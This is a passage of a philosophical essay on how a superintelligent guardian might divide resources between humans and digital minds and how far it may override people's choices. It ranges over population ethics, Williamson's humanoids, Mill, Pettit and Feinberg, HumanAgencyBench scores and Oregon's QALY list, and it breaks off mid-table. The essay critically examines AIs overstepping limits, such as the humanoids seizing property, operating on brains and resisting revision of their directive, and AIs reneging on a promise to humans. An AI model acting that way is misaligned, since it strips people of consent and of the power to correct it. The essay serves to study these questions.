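Hong's own theory applies the prioritarian idea to groups. The guardian adds up the welfare of all humans, adds up the welfare of all digital minds separately, and gives each further gain less weight the more welfare the group already has. He writes the overall good of a population X as

O(X) = g(wₛ(xₛ)) + g(wₕ(xₕ)).

Here xₛ and xₕ are the resources for digital minds and humans, wₛ and wₕ turn those resources into each group's total welfare, and g is a function that rises more and more slowly, such as a square root.

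Suppose the guardian has 100 units and gives x of them to humans and the rest to digital minds. With a square root, it maximises √x + √(1000(100 − x)). Giving humans slightly more increases the first term at the rate 1/(2√x) and reduces the second at the rate √1000/(2√(100 − x)). These rates are equal when digital minds have 1,000 times as much as humans, so x is about 0.1.

| Rule | Humans get | Digital minds get | Score of the division |
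| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Total utilitarianism | 0 | 100 | 1,000 × 100 = 100,000 |
| Prioritarianism, square root | 0 | 100 | 1,000 minds × √100 = 10,000 |
| Hong's view, square root | 0.1 | 99.9 | √0.1 + √99,900 ≈ 316.4 |
| Hong's view, fourth root | 9.1 | 90.9 | ⁴√9.1 + ⁴√90,900 ≈ 19.1 |
| Hong's view, logarithm | 50 | 50 | ln 50 + ln 50,000 ≈ 14.7 |

Ordinary prioritarianism gives the human nothing only if the guardian is free to make more digital minds. If there is one human and one digital mind, no more will be made, and each gains in proportion to what it receives, the square-root version also gives the human 0.1 units. With ten digital minds to one human, her share drops to 0.01, and it approaches zero as more copies are made. Hong's view has an advantage when digital minds can reproduce in seconds, because the copies share one group's account and so don't change the division.

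A tenth of one percent is a billion times the trillionth that a slightly kind AI might offer. With a square root, the human share falls to a trillionth only if digital minds are about a trillion times as efficient as humans. But the square root barely penalizes human extinction, since giving humans nothing lowers the score only from 316.4 to 316.2, or one part in 2,000. A logarithm instead scores a group with no welfare at minus infinity, and it gives humans half of everything however efficient the digital minds are. Hong picked the square root because it is simple. He describes his theory as a framework that doesn't yet specify a function, so a guardian that adopted it would have to choose one, and with it humanity's share.

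### Why groups should count

Hong supports the theory with three cases. Two equally qualified and equally well-off people apply for a job, and many people would favour the one from a historically marginalised group. A developer can build a mall that adds 1,000 units of welfare for humans, or leave the land to 100 polar bears whose welfare totals 500 units, and many would save the bears. Two groups are now equally well off, but one used to oppress the other, and many think the former oppressors owe reparations. Hong says concern for the welfare of groups explains all three judgments without making diversity or justice a separate value.

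Using one theory to explain all three cases is simple, but each case has a competing explanation. Someone who wants to save the polar bears may care about the species continuing to exist, and would feel much the same if each bear's life were dull and worth one unit instead of five. Under Hong's formula, the duller lives would weaken the case for saving them. A group also feels nothing beyond what its members feel. The formula gives a person's pain more or less weight depending on how well others in her category are doing, which could be hard to justify to her. It could favor a contented human who wants a slightly better boat over a digital mind in some distress.

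Hong accepts that his view will sometimes favour a better-off individual from a worse-off group, and thinks this is necessary to stop large numbers of needy digital minds from crowding out humans. He also considers the objection that, if ancient Egyptians had a golden age, the guardian might have to give a chocolate bar to a non-Egyptian instead of an equally hungry Egyptian. Hong considers this sensitivity to the past an advantage, since reparations depend on it too.

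Hong's most worrying case has a few extremely well-off royals and an enormous population whose lives are barely worth living. The population may have more total welfare than the royals, so the formula can rank adding one mediocre royal above doubling the welfare of everyone else. Hong suggests measuring group welfare with less weight on numbers, though he admits this has its own problems. His other reply is to accept the result, because a rule that always favoured the larger population might require humans to give everything to insects.

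### Who draws the boundaries

Hong's theory becomes ordinary utilitarianism if everybody belongs to one group, and ordinary prioritarianism if each individual is a separate group. Both give everything to digital minds, so he needs a reason to group individuals by whether they are human or digital, and not by an arbitrary trait such as how many hairs they have. He suggests that a grouping matters when it helps explain a vast difference in welfare, as grouping humans and digital minds separately would.

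This is plausible for those two groups, but the division also depends on how many groups the guardian counts on each side. With a square root, counting humans as 100 equally efficient cultures and digital minds as one group raises humanity's share from 0.1 units to 9.1. Counting digital minds as 100 groups and humans as one lowers humanity's share to 0.001. Shulman and Bostrom expect some digital minds to differ from each other more than a human mind differs from a cat's, so a guardian could reasonably count many groups of them.

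Hong replies that no theory can identify the relevant groups without using judgments about which divisions of resources are better. He compares this with the philosopher David Lewis's theory of counterfactuals, which depends on how similar possible worlds are, though people judge that similarity partly by deciding which counterfactuals are true. The reply is reasonable for a philosopher refining a theory, but less helpful to a guardian using the theory to decide how to divide resources, because the guardian must already have some idea of the right division before it can identify the groups.

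Without a further rule, a guardian could raise the score by creating new groups. One group with 1,000 units of welfare scores √1000, or about 32, while the same people split into two groups with 500 units each score about 45. Hong's example is a society that starts mildly oppressing bald people, which makes them a separate group and raises the total although nobody has gained. To block this, he adopts the principle that populations containing different groups are incomparable. Creating a group by oppression then makes the world neither better nor worse, which he admits is unsavoury.

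Under the same principle, a guardian has no reason to create digital minds. Once it has created them, Hong says, wiping out humans would make the world worse, because the human group exists in every outcome still available. But suppose the guardian introduces digital minds ten at a time, with each batch forming a new group. Under the principle, none of those steps makes the world worse. Hong answers that nobody could do this in practice, because each group would need completely different social treatment. That is a fair answer about human governments, but Tegmark's benevolent dictator, which already runs separate sectors with their own laws, might manage it.

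### A compromise of one part in 10,000

The problem also arises for people who don't aim to maximise welfare. Suppose a guardian pays an equal basic income to everyone, including digital minds. As digital minds multiply, the payment falls below what a human needs to live on. If the guardian tries to provide equal benefits instead, the money goes to those who cost least to support. Shulman and Bostrom imagine it buying a year of life for a digital mind rather than a day for a human. The guardian could limit copying, which they argue need not be unfair. Human societies would probably restrict reproduction too if people could make a baby every few minutes by pouring garden waste into a machine.

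Shulman and Bostrom compare giving everything to humans, giving everything to super-beneficiaries, and giving super-beneficiaries 99.99% and humans 0.01%. A total utilitarian would consider the split about 99.99% as good as giving super-beneficiaries everything. From an ordinary human point of view, the split might be more than 90% as good as humans having everything, because the total resources would be so vast. If the resources are the 2 × 10²¹ stars within reach, humanity's 0.01% is about 24 million stars for each person now alive. Hong's square-root formula also gives humans 0.01% if digital minds are 10,000 times as efficient as humans, though Shulman and Bostrom did not derive their figure from a formula.

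A guardian certain of total utilitarianism would still prefer to give humans nothing. Shulman and Bostrom recommend the split as a hedge against moral error and as a sensible bargain between parties who don't yet know which will prevail. Once a guardian has prevailed, humans have little to bargain with, so their share depends on the guardian's moral doubts or on commitments that someone built into it earlier.

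They suggest that one way to keep the bargain is to create a large majority of happy digital minds that want to uphold it. They ask whether engineering beings to consent is acceptable, given that many people would object to parents genetically engineering obedient children. They answer that a programmer, unlike a parent, has no natural default to leave in place and must choose some preferences. That makes a choice unavoidable, but it doesn't justify choosing preferences that favour her own species. They add that engineers might avoid the suppressed inner conflict that an obedient child could suffer, which would address the worry about the minds' welfare better than the worry about their consent.

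### Letting the AIs decide, except nearby

In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, a guest essay for the research organisation Forethought, the blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026) argues that humans should eventually hand most high-stakes decisions to AIs that change their values in response to good moral arguments. According to the essay, nearly all past societies committed serious wrongs without recognising them, and future humans might neglect digital minds on an enormous scale. Before the handoff, people should have strong evidence that the AIs are not scheming and are good at philosophy. The AIs should also have stable preferences, be far more intelligent than humans, and have proved themselves on smaller decisions, such as running a company.

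The essay offers a compromise to people who don't want AIs to run their lives. Humans would have full control of the solar system and a large share of resources, while AIs would decide what to do with the rest of the cosmos. Most people care little about distant galaxies, so they would give up little that they want. The solar system has only one of the 2 × 10²¹ stars, far less than a trillionth of them, but it includes Earth, which a guardian offering humans a trillionth might not spare. Someone who wants to keep the valley where her grandparents are buried would care more about where humanity's share is than how large it is.

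The compromise could conflict with the essay's demand that the AIs stay open to changing their values until they are quite certain they have the right ones. Suppose they conclude after a century of reflection that the solar system would do far more good in the hands of digital minds. They must then either keep a promise they think is a moral mistake or take the solar system back. Bentham's Bulldog accepts that humans might go on making serious moral errors nearby and thinks this is worth it for good values everywhere else. That explains why the AIs might agree to the deal, but not why they would stick to it. The essay also suggests a legal process for humans to take back control if the handoff happens early, but this would work only if the AIs obeyed the law.

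One commenter argued that whoever can rewrite an AI could make it virtuous, wait until it had political power, and then change it. Bentham's Bulldog replied that AIs under the sway of corporations or states presumably wouldn't be virtuous, and that the proposal covers only AIs that are. This doesn't answer the objection, because the AI could be virtuous when it is given power and be changed afterward. The essay's safeguard is to require leading AIs from different companies to agree, but the same commenter thought a conspiracy could manipulate all of them.

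Another commenter asked why an AI aligned with human values would accept a morality that differs sharply from them, and whether it would count as misaligned if it did. The essay proposes that the AIs follow objective moral truths if these exist and a compromise among human values if they don't. People would then have to trust the AIs to judge whether such truths exist. The essay suggests testing the AIs' ability with philosophy benchmarks and surveys of philosophers. These could show that an AI argues well, but philosophers disagree about population ethics, so there is no agreed answer against which to check an AI's view of how much humans should get.

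The essay also considers leaving humans in charge with AIs as advisers. It compares a human veto to letting a novice overrule the chess champion Magnus Carlsen. The analogy works well for technical questions, where people agree on the goal. It is weaker for questions about a person's own life, because someone who refuses to have her brain uploaded isn't claiming to be better at philosophy than the AI. One sympathetic commenter made a related distinction between running society and running one's own life. Most people already have almost no influence over how society is run, and might have more freedom in their own lives under a benevolent AI.

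### How much value a comfortable future holds

Much might be lost if humans kept everything. In *No Easy Eutopia*, an essay in MacAskill's *Better Futures* (2025), Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill describe a "common-sense utopia" in which a hundred billion people are wonderfully happy and free to do almost anything that doesn't harm others. War has ended, nature has recovered, and animals and digital minds suffer very little. Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that even this future could have only a small fraction of the achievable value.

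They measure a future's value by comparing it with gambles, on a scale where extinction is 0 and the best feasible future is 1. A future is worth 0.5 if it is exactly as good as a coin toss between the two. They stress that ranking outcomes this way doesn't commit anyone to taking the gamble, since it might be wrong to risk other people's lives.

Whether the common-sense utopia scores badly depends mainly on how value grows with resources. On views where value grows in proportion to resources, such as total utilitarianism, a civilisation that filled the Milky Way and left the other galaxies unused would achieve about one 20-billionth of the possible value, and one that stayed in the solar system would achieve far less. A larger civilisation could still fall far short on these views, because the best use of a given amount of matter may produce much more value than almost any other use, and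 it may not involve humans.

Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that most views that put an upper limit on value are demanding too. Many people accept such a limit because they find it absurd that a tiny chance of filling the universe could be worth more than a guaranteed utopia. If the limit applies to the value of the whole universe, which probably contains many other civilisations, humanity's contribution is such a small part of the total that value still grows almost in proportion to it. If the limit applies only to what humanity adds, and the view counts good and bad things separately, then devoting even one part in 10²² of resources to bad things can prevent the future from reaching half the achievable value.

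The common-sense utopia can be good enough on a view that puts a low limit on the difference humanity makes and subtracts the bad from the good before applying the limit. Moorhouse and MacAskill find such a view implausible because a future with a million galaxies of misery could also be good enough, as long as other galaxies held enough happiness to cancel out the misery and one star had a utopia.

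Their argument covers only views that can compare any two futures. Hong's theory and strong person-affecting views can't, because they treat populations with different groups as incomparable. Someone who holds either view can regard a future with only humans as no worse than one full of digital minds. A total utilitarian must regard it as worse, but has almost no reason to take the solar system from humans if the guardian uses everything else well, because one star is such a small part of the total.

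## Guarding people from harm: Williamson's humanoids

The guardians discussed so far have to weigh humans against other uses of their resources, but Jack Williamson imagined one whose only purpose is to look after them. In his novelette *With Folded Hands* (Astounding Science Fiction, 1947), small black robots arrive in the town of Two Rivers with the motto "To serve and obey, and guard men from harm." They call themselves humanoids, and a single great brain on the distant planet Wing IV runs them all.

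Underhill, the main character, sells an older, clumsier kind of robot. A humanoid visits his office and asks him to sign over his property in exchange for its service. It calls the document a formality, then tells him he has no real choice, because human enterprise is no longer necessary. It doesn't need to threaten him. That same day, one of his salesmen gets a humanoid at home, learns that he no longer has to work, and quits; a customer wants a refund on the robot she bought last week; and the bank, which has seen the humanoids' deposit, refuses Underhill another loan.

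The humanoids then begin to impose bans. Underhill, upset by his meeting at the bank, drives through a stop light. A humanoid catches up with him and explains that driving is too dangerous for humans. It adds that every car will soon have a humanoid driver, and that the town won't need police once the humanoids supervise everybody completely. The humanoids rebuild his house with doors that only they can open. They shave him so that he never holds a razor, and take away hobbies and most toys. They also prevent suicide. Kirkus Reviews' *The Humanoids*, a review of an edition that combines the story with its sequel, sums up what they forbid as anything dangerous, exciting or new.

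The humanoids operate on the brains of people who stay unhappy. According to Troynovant's *Perfect Servants*, the operation removes the impulse to rebel and even the memory of rebellion. One patient is Underhill's lodger, Sledge, who invented the humanoids. A force he discovered had led to a war that destroyed his planet, so he built robots to protect people and made sure that no human, including himself, could ever turn them to another use. He tries to destroy the brain on Wing IV, fails, and comes back from surgery contented, with no memory of his earlier life. Underhill hurriedly assures the humanoids that he is perfectly happy and doesn't need an operation.

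### What the directive requires and what it leaves out

The humanoids aren't malicious. *“With Folded Hands” by Jack Williamson* (2021), a post on the blog Schlock Value, calls this the real genius of the story, since the robots are extremely helpful. But not everything they do follows from their instructions.

| What the humanoids do | How the directive leads to it | A limit that would have prevented it |
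| --- | --- | --- |
| Take over all driving | They drive more safely than people | A level of risk that people may accept |
| Take away tools and toys | Almost any object can injure someone | The same, or an exception for consent |
| Prevent every suicide | Death counts as a harm | An exception for settled, informed decisions, which many people would reject |
| Take over firms and property | It doesn't; this is just an efficient way to introduce the service | A rule against taking property without free consent |
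| Operate on unhappy people | Only if unhappiness counts as a harm | A rule against altering people without consent |
| Resist any change to the directive | It doesn't; Sledge designed them that way | A procedure for revision |

The directive doesn't say what to do when its instructions conflict. The humanoids obey an order for dinner but not an order to let Underhill keep his car, so in practice they rank protection above obedience. Troynovant compares the directive with Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics, which do contain a ranking. Asimov's robots must obey humans unless that would conflict with the First Law, which forbids them to injure a human or allow one to come to harm through inaction. Adding this ranking to the directive wouldn't have saved Underhill's car, because the humanoids already follow it.

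A limit on acceptable risk would have helped, but it is hard to specify. Suppose a drive to work carries a 1 in 10 million chance of death, and the guardian permits any trip with a risk below 1 in a million. Underhill may then drive. But if he makes 500 trips a year for 40 years, his total risk is about 1 in 500, and a guardian that applied the same limit to a lifetime would forbid him to drive. The hedonist guardian that considered the climber's request at least counted the pleasure she would gain. The humanoids' directive covers only harm, so no amount of enjoyment can justify even a tiny risk.

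Whether the humanoids may operate on people depends on what counts as harm. One humanoid tells Underhill that they cannot injure a human being except to prevent greater injury to another. Cutting out Sledge's memories breaks that rule unless the humanoids think they have not injured him. A hedonist might agree with them, since Sledge feels better afterwards. On the preference view, they have thwarted what he wanted most and replaced that desire with ones that are easier to satisfy. The threat of surgery also makes people's reports of happiness unreliable evidence for the guardian, because once people know that unhappiness leads to an operation, they will all say they are happy, as Underhill does.

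The directive also treats harm to oneself and harm to others alike. John Stuart Mill, in *On Liberty* (1859), argued that society may use power over a competent adult against his will only to prevent harm to others, not for his own good. Underhill might have killed a pedestrian when he ran the light, so Mill could accept traffic laws and perhaps even humanoid drivers, but he would not accept the humanoids taking Underhill's hammer. Some of Mill's reasons for this rule hold up better than others against a guardian that knows more than the people it protects.

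### Who knows a person's interests best

Mill thought that even the most ordinary people know far more about their own feelings and circumstances than anyone else can. Outsiders have to rely on general assumptions, which may be wrong, or right but misapplied. He thought that when the public interferes in someone's private conduct, it probably does so wrongly and in the wrong place.

Economists have tested a version of this claim by comparing gifts of money with gifts of goods. In *Testing Paternalism*, Jesse Cunha (2014) analysed a food programme that the Mexican government introduced as an experiment in about 200 poor villages. The government randomly assigned villages to receive monthly food parcels, cash or, for the time being, nothing. The cash was 150 pesos a month, then about $14, and the parcels were worth somewhat more at local shop prices. If the paternalist worry were right, families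 given cash would have eaten worse or spent more on drink. Cunha found no increase in spending on alcohol or tobacco. Total food consumption rose by similar amounts with parcels and with cash. The parcels changed which foods people ate, but they did not make children meaningfully healthier than the cash did.

The charity GiveDirectly has made larger transfers in Kenya, with no conditions on how people spend them. Johannes Haushofer and Jeremy Shapiro (2016) randomly assigned poor rural households to receive $404, $1,525 (both adjusted for local prices) or nothing. Nine months after the payments began, households that received money were consuming about $193 a month, compared with $158 for those that didn't. Recipients reported better psychological well-being and did not spend more on alcohol or tobacco.

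In a later trial, researchers randomly divided 653 villages into treatment and control groups, and more than 10,500 poor households received about $1,000 each. For *Can Cash Transfers Save Lives?*, Michael Walker and colleagues (2025) then collected records of over 100,000 births in the area. Among recipients' children, deaths before the age of one were 48% lower and deaths before five were 45% lower, though nobody had told the families to spend the money on health. Walker and colleagues trace much of the effect to the weeks around birth, when mothers who had received money were more likely to deliver in a hospital and could stop working in late pregnancy.

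These results are strong evidence against the idea that poor people waste money, but weaker evidence that they choose better than a provider would. The Kenyan trials compared cash with no cash. Of these three studies, only Cunha's compared recipients' choices with a provider's, and that provider was a government agency that sent every household the same box. A superintelligence might know that a particular pregnancy will go wrong and send a surgeon. Although the average results were good, some of the families in Kenya presumably bought a new roof and then lost a baby that a hospital could have saved.

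The trials also measured food, illness and survival, for which all three views of welfare have much the same practical implications. They don't show whether people choose well between a long life and a dangerous hobby, and no trial could show this unless researchers first decided what choosing well means. The mothers could use their money because somebody else had built the hospitals, whereas a guardian would decide what cash could buy.

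So Mill's argument from knowledge might well fail against a superintelligence, at least on questions such as which medicine to take. It keeps some force where what is best for a person is not yet settled. The climber who loves both mountains and her grandchildren may not settle how much each matters to her until she has to choose. A guardian could predict her decision, but that decision is part of what makes one option better for her.

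### Choosing as part of a good life

Mill had another argument, which doesn't depend on people choosing well. He wrote that a person with tolerable common sense does best to lay out his life in his own way because it is his own, even if it isn't the best way in itself. If choosing is part of welfare, a guardian that chooses correctly still takes something away. Suppose a career that a woman picks herself would be worth 70 to her, the guardian's pick would be worth 80, and having made the choice is worth 15. She is better off choosing for herself, because her total is 85. But if the guardian can find her a career worth 100, she is better off without the choice. The value of autonomy therefore counts against paternalism, but a capable enough guardian could outweigh it by choosing much better than she would.

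In *When Autonomy Breaks*, the legal scholar Joshua Krook (2025) rejects this kind of trade. He describes a well-meaning AI that puts all of humanity under a conservatorship, the legal arrangement in which a guardian decides for an adult who cannot manage their own affairs. People would have to choose between submitting to the AI and deciding for themselves with worse results. Krook holds that no reward can compensate for the loss of autonomy. He supports this by rebutting the "happy slave" argument of George Fitzhugh and other defenders of American slavery, who claimed in the 1850s that slaves were content and well provided for. Krook answers that people without freedom cannot be truly happy, and he cites Frederick Douglass, who had escaped from slavery and wrote that slaves sing most when they are most unhappy.

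Douglass's remark shows that the observers misread the singing. A guardian that could read people's brains wouldn't need to guess, and it might find that some of the slaves really were content. The better answer to Fitzhugh is that slavery would have been wrong even if he had been right about their happiness. That supports Krook's view that autonomy matters apart from pleasure, but not his claim that nothing can compensate for losing any of it. People give up some autonomy to join armies and monasteries, and patients in severe pain accept drugs that cloud their judgment.

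Krook is more persuasive on how small losses add up. If an AI chooses better dinners, jobs and partners than people do, each person has a good reason to hand over each decision, and people who stop making decisions lose the skill. Mill's claim that people know their own interests best then becomes less true over time. A guardian that tested whether people could manage without it would find more and more reason to stay in control, partly because it had been making their decisions for them.

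Mill also wanted people to try different ways of living, because nobody can tell in advance which will turn out well. A superintelligence might be able to predict the results, which would weaken this argument, but variety would still help protect people from the guardian's mistakes. Suppose the guardian correctly answers 99 in 100 questions about how to live, while people left to themselves correctly answer 80. The people make far more mistakes, but different people make different ones, and their neighbours can see what happened. The guardian applies its one mistake to everybody, so nobody is left living differently to show that something is wrong. Tegmark's benevolent dictator keeps some variety through its themed sectors, although it chooses the sectors itself, while the humanoids keep none.

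### Living under a kind master

The philosopher Philip Pettit has an objection that doesn't depend on what the guardian knows or on how people feel. In *Republicanism* (1997), he argues that a person is unfree if someone else has the power to interfere in her choices at will, even if that power is never used. A slave with a kind master may do as he likes all day, but only with the master's permission, and he has reason to keep the master in a good mood. Pettit calls this domination. He thinks a law can restrict people without dominating them if they have enough control over it to force it to follow their interests.

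On Pettit's view, a guardian's benevolence cannot make people free. Even Tegmark's hidden protector god would dominate them completely. The humanoids are an unusual case because they can't act on a whim. Sledge fixed their directive so firmly that they cannot become cruel, and their behaviour is fully predictable. Pettit would still consider the people of Two Rivers unfree, even under a wiser directive, because they have no control over it.

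Matthew Kramer, a legal philosopher, disputes the underlying idea with the example of a gentle giant. The giant is strong enough to subjugate everyone in his village but hates the thought of it, and goes to live alone in the hills. Kramer thinks freedom depends on how likely interference is, so the villagers lose very little of it by living near the giant. Kramer and Pettit could both condemn the humanoids, which interfere constantly, but they would disagree about a guardian that will almost certainly never interfere.

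Kramer's view depends heavily on the word "almost". The villagers can watch the giant for years and run away if he changes, but people who depend on a guardian have nowhere to go, and they may be poor judges of whether a mind much cleverer than theirs will stay the same. Still, Pettit's objection doesn't show that people should refuse a guardian. Someone with a dying child might accept domination in return for a cure, and it would be hard to call her irrational. But if Pettit is right, providing for people more generously doesn't make them any less dominated. Only a share in the power to revise the arrangement would do that, and Sledge designed it so that nobody has one.

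### Checking that a choice is voluntary

The case for paternalism is strongest where people fail by their own standards. Sarah Conly argues in *Against Autonomy* (2013) that people are bad at choosing the means to their own ends, and that a law may stop them smoking because most smokers also want to live long and healthy lives. This doesn't require anyone to tell smokers what they ought to value. Gerald Dworkin's *Paternalism* (1972) compares limited interference to an insurance policy. Odysseus ordered his men to tie him to the mast and ignore his later orders because he knew the Sirens' song would overpower him. Dworkin thought rational people would agree in advance to similar protection against dangerous and irreversible decisions, provided the authorities bore a heavy burden of proof and used the least restrictive means.

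Joel Feinberg distinguished hard from soft paternalism, a distinction that would have changed most of what happens in Two Rivers. Hard paternalism, which he rejected, overrides a fully voluntary choice for the person's own good. Soft paternalism allows interference when the choice isn't voluntary enough, or for as long as it takes to find out whether it is. The distinction builds on Mill's example of a man about to step onto an unsafe bridge when there is no time to warn him. A bystander may pull him back, because the man doesn't want to fall into the river. But if the man knows about the danger and still wants to cross, Mill thought the bystander should let him.

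Underhill did not choose to take a risk when he drove that afternoon, because he was so angry about the bank that he didn't notice the light. A guardian that followed Feinberg would have driven him home and given him back his keys the next morning. The humanoids treat one involuntary mistake as a reason to end human driving altogether.

Feinberg holds that the more dangerous and irreversible a choice is, the more voluntary it must be. That is sensible, but a superintelligence could exploit it. It might be able to trace every decision to something the person didn't choose, such as a childhood fear or a skipped breakfast. If any such influence disqualifies a choice, no choice is voluntary, and soft paternalism permits everything hard paternalism does. Feinberg required only enough voluntariness for the stakes, rather than perfect voluntariness. A guardian would need a fixed standard of voluntariness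 and a deadline for its checks.

Because the guardian knows more, it also has less need to use force. If the climber has misjudged the ice, it can show her why, and she will probably change her plans. If she understands the danger and still wants to go, the disagreement is no longer about facts, and the guardian's greater knowledge of ice doesn't settle it. Addiction is harder, because the addict may agree with the guardian about the danger and take the drug anyway. An arrangement like Odysseus's would suit him, as long as he asked to be restrained while he was sober.

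Current AI assistants can't stop anybody from climbing, but they do answer people who are about to make decisions. *HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) measured how 25 language models handle such conversations. One model wrote 500 simulated user messages for each of the six behaviours tested. Another marked each reply, starting from ten points and deducting points for listed faults. A model that never lost a point would score 100%.

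| Behaviour | What the simulated user does | Average score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Avoid value manipulation | States an unusual value that conflicts with, say, money | 42.1% |
| Correct misinformation | Includes one false claim in a long paragraph | 39.6% |
| Defer important decisions | Asks the model to make a major life decision | 39.2% |
| Encourage learning | Asks for guidance without the answer | 33.5% |
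| Maintain social boundaries | Proposes a personal or professional relationship | 33.0% |
| Ask clarifying questions | Leaves out crucial information | 24.2% |

Feinberg would allow checks such as correcting a false belief or asking what someone means, but the models often skipped them. On asking clarifying questions, 12 older models scored below 10%, while the newest, such as GPT-5 and Claude 4.1 Opus, scored between 62% and 81%. When a user asked for a life decision, the typical reply expressed hesitation and then recommended something anyway. Anthropic's models averaged 59.5% on that test and xAI's averaged 17.8%. Anthropic's models supported users' agency most overall but scored lowest, at 25.1%, on accepting an unusual value. If a user cared more about palindromes than money, they were more likely than other developers' models to steer the user towards the money.

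The test of important decisions contains its own value judgement. The simulated user explains why she wants the model to decide, perhaps because she is under stress, and the model scores well by declining. This is mildly paternalistic, because it protects her agency against her stated wish. Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge this. They consider the gap between agreeing with users and supporting their agency a useful feature of the test, and they ask developers not to treat the scores as a target.

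They also asked 468 people to rate 900 of the replies. The marking model agreed moderately with the average human rating (0.58 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement), but individual raters agreed less with the average of the other raters (0.32). People seem to disagree considerably about what supporting someone's agency involves. Each test was a single message in English, so the scores don't cover the slow handover of decisions that worries Krook.

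### When there is nothing left to do

Even a guardian that respected every voluntary choice might leave people with little worth choosing. On the evening before the humanoids take over, Underhill whistles as he mends a sagging screen on his kitchen door. He once hoped to build nuclear power plants. The humanoids could do both jobs better, so even a guardian that let him keep his hammer would make his work unnecessary.

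In *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom (2024) calls this a "post-instrumental" condition, in which nobody needs human effort for any practical purpose. In a review of the same name, the philosopher Matthew Hammerton (2024) explains that the book distinguishes shallow redundancy, the loss of jobs, from deep redundancy, in which even self-improvement becomes pointless. Under deep redundancy, tiny machines can condition a person's muscles during sleep, and an AI can edit new skills into the brain.

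In response to job losses, Bostrom recommends a culture that teaches people to enjoy leisure through arts, sport, nature, games and conversation, and he gives historical precedents. Another GiveDirectly trial, in Kenya, provides a little evidence on whether guaranteed support makes people idle. Abhijit Banerjee and colleagues (2023) studied 44 villages where every adult had been promised about $22 a month for twelve years. After two years, people there were not working less overall, though some had moved from wage labour into their own businesses. But they still had fields and shops to look after, and $22 a month did not make their work redundant.

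Bostrom suggests, among other things, that a life of deep redundancy could be so full of pleasure and beauty that it makes up for any lack of meaning. People could also have what he calls artificial purpose, in the form of tasks and challenges that an AI designs to stretch their abilities. The humanoids could hardly provide these, since a worthwhile challenge usually involves a risk of getting hurt, or at least of failing badly. A guardian that followed Feinberg could provide them if it was willing to let people's failures stand.

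Artificial purpose seems to work for some goals and not for others. Computers have played better chess than any human for decades, but people still play because they want to win by their own moves. If Underhill wants to mend the door himself, nobody can do it for him. But suppose he wanted to build power plants to supply Two Rivers with electricity. The town now has all it can use, and a practice plant that supplies nobody would not give him what he wanted.

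Thaddeus Metz, a philosopher who writes on meaning in life, has a theory that explains why. He holds that a life is meaningful only if it is oriented towards the good in a way that produces value in the world, and Bostrom accepts that redundant people could not meet this condition. But Bostrom asks why it isn't enough to love and appreciate the good that already exists, which people in his utopia would have more opportunity to do than anyone has now. His own theory of meaning allows for this, so a musician whose guardian plays better than she ever will could find meaning in listening well.

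Hammerton finds Bostrom's discussion effective but thinks it stops too early. To claim that wonderful experiences make up for lost meaning, Bostrom would need an account of how much each contributes to a life, and he doesn't defend one. Nor does he defend his theory of meaning systematically against its rivals. A philosopher can leave both questions open, but a guardian has to decide whether to mend the door or leave it for Underhill, so it would need to know how much his satisfaction in the work matters compared with a week of flies in the kitchen.

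The economist Robin Hanson, on his blog Overcoming Bias, doubts that people would share Bostrom's idea of a good life. He thinks the book describes a good life for someone like Bostrom, an academic in a rich Western society, and neglects people who value honour, victory over their enemies, or vast numbers of descendants. He also thinks humans are unlikely to stay rich and in control for long in a world of far more capable creatures. His first criticism matters more for a guardian, since a guardian would already be in control. It could offer tournaments to people who want honour. It would have to disappoint would-be conquerors or give them simulated enemies, which they might not accept, and it would soon run out of land for people who wanted a million grandchildren.

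## Scoring need by formula: Oregon's treatment list and Arkansas's home care

Two American states have used formulas to decide how much care poor and disabled people get. In 1990 Oregon ranked medical treatments by value for money. In 2016 Arkansas began using software to set how many hours of help disabled people received at home. Both schemes were part of Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes that the states run and the federal government helps fund. Officials in both states had to turn people's needs into numbers, and people who disliked the results could object in public or go to court.

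Around 1990 about 16% of Oregonians had no health insurance. Medicaid mostly covered people in particular categories, such as families with dependent children, with incomes well below the poverty line. *Priority setting in health care*, a review of several countries' efforts, puts Oregon's old cut-off at 58% of that line. The state proposed to cover everyone below the line and pay for fewer treatments. If money ran short, it would remove treatments from the bottom of a list rather than people from the programme.

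A 1989 law created an eleven-member Health Services Commission to write the list. DiPrete and Coffman, who were both on the state's staff, describe its work in *A Brief History of Health Services Prioritization in Oregon*. The commission ranked pairs of a condition and a treatment, such as pneumonia and antibiotics. It asked hundreds of specialists what usually happens to patients with and without each treatment. Their answers showed what each treatment does, but not how much curing a cough matters compared with saving a leg.

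### Putting a number on a cough

The commission used quality-adjusted life years (QALYs) for that. QALYs require a judgment about what fraction of a healthy year a year with each condition is worth, and researchers usually ask the public. In a "time trade-off", a person says how much of her life she would give up to be rid of a condition. If she would give up two years out of ten, a year with the condition counts as 0.8. In a "standard gamble", she chooses between a certain outcome and a risky one. The easiest method is to have her place the condition on a scale from death to perfect health.

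Oregon used the easy method, adapting a questionnaire called the Quality of Well-Being scale. The psychologist Robert Kaplan and his colleagues had based it on interviews with 866 San Diego residents in the 1970s. *Oregon's Survey of Public Health-State Preferences*, an appendix to a congressional evaluation of the plan, explains the arithmetic. Everyone starts at 1 and loses a set amount for each symptom and limitation. Someone with a bad cough (0.257) who spends most of the day in bed (0.077) and can wash and dress but not work (0.061) scores 0.605. Wearing glasses takes off 0.101, so ten years in glasses count as about nine years in good health.

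Oregon State University collected the state's own weights by telephone in early 1990, completing 1,001 interviews from about 4,500 calls. People rated six limitations and 23 symptoms on a scale from 0 (as bad as death) to 100 (good health). Interviewers asked them to imagine that each problem was permanent and that nothing else was wrong with them.

*The Oregon Plan*, an Australian account written while the plan was still awaiting approval, describes how the commission combined these weights with duration and cost. In symbols, the score was

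cost per QALY = C / (Y × (Q₁ − Q₀)),

where C is the cost of the treatment, Y is the number of years its benefit lasts, and Q₁ and Q₀ are the patient's expected quality of life with and without it. The lower the cost per QALY, the higher the treatment stood on the list.

### Tooth caps and appendixes

The 1990 draft embarrassed the commission. Baron and Ubel (2001), in *The desire to revise a priority list based on cost-effectiveness*, recall that it ranked dental caps for an exposed tooth about level with surgery for appendicitis and for ectopic pregnancy, a pregnancy outside the womb that can kill the woman. David Hadorn, a physician whom the commission listed among its expert advisers, published the underlying figures in the medical journal JAMA in 1991.

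| Treatment | Cost | Gain in quality of life | Years of benefit | QALYs gained | Cost per QALY |
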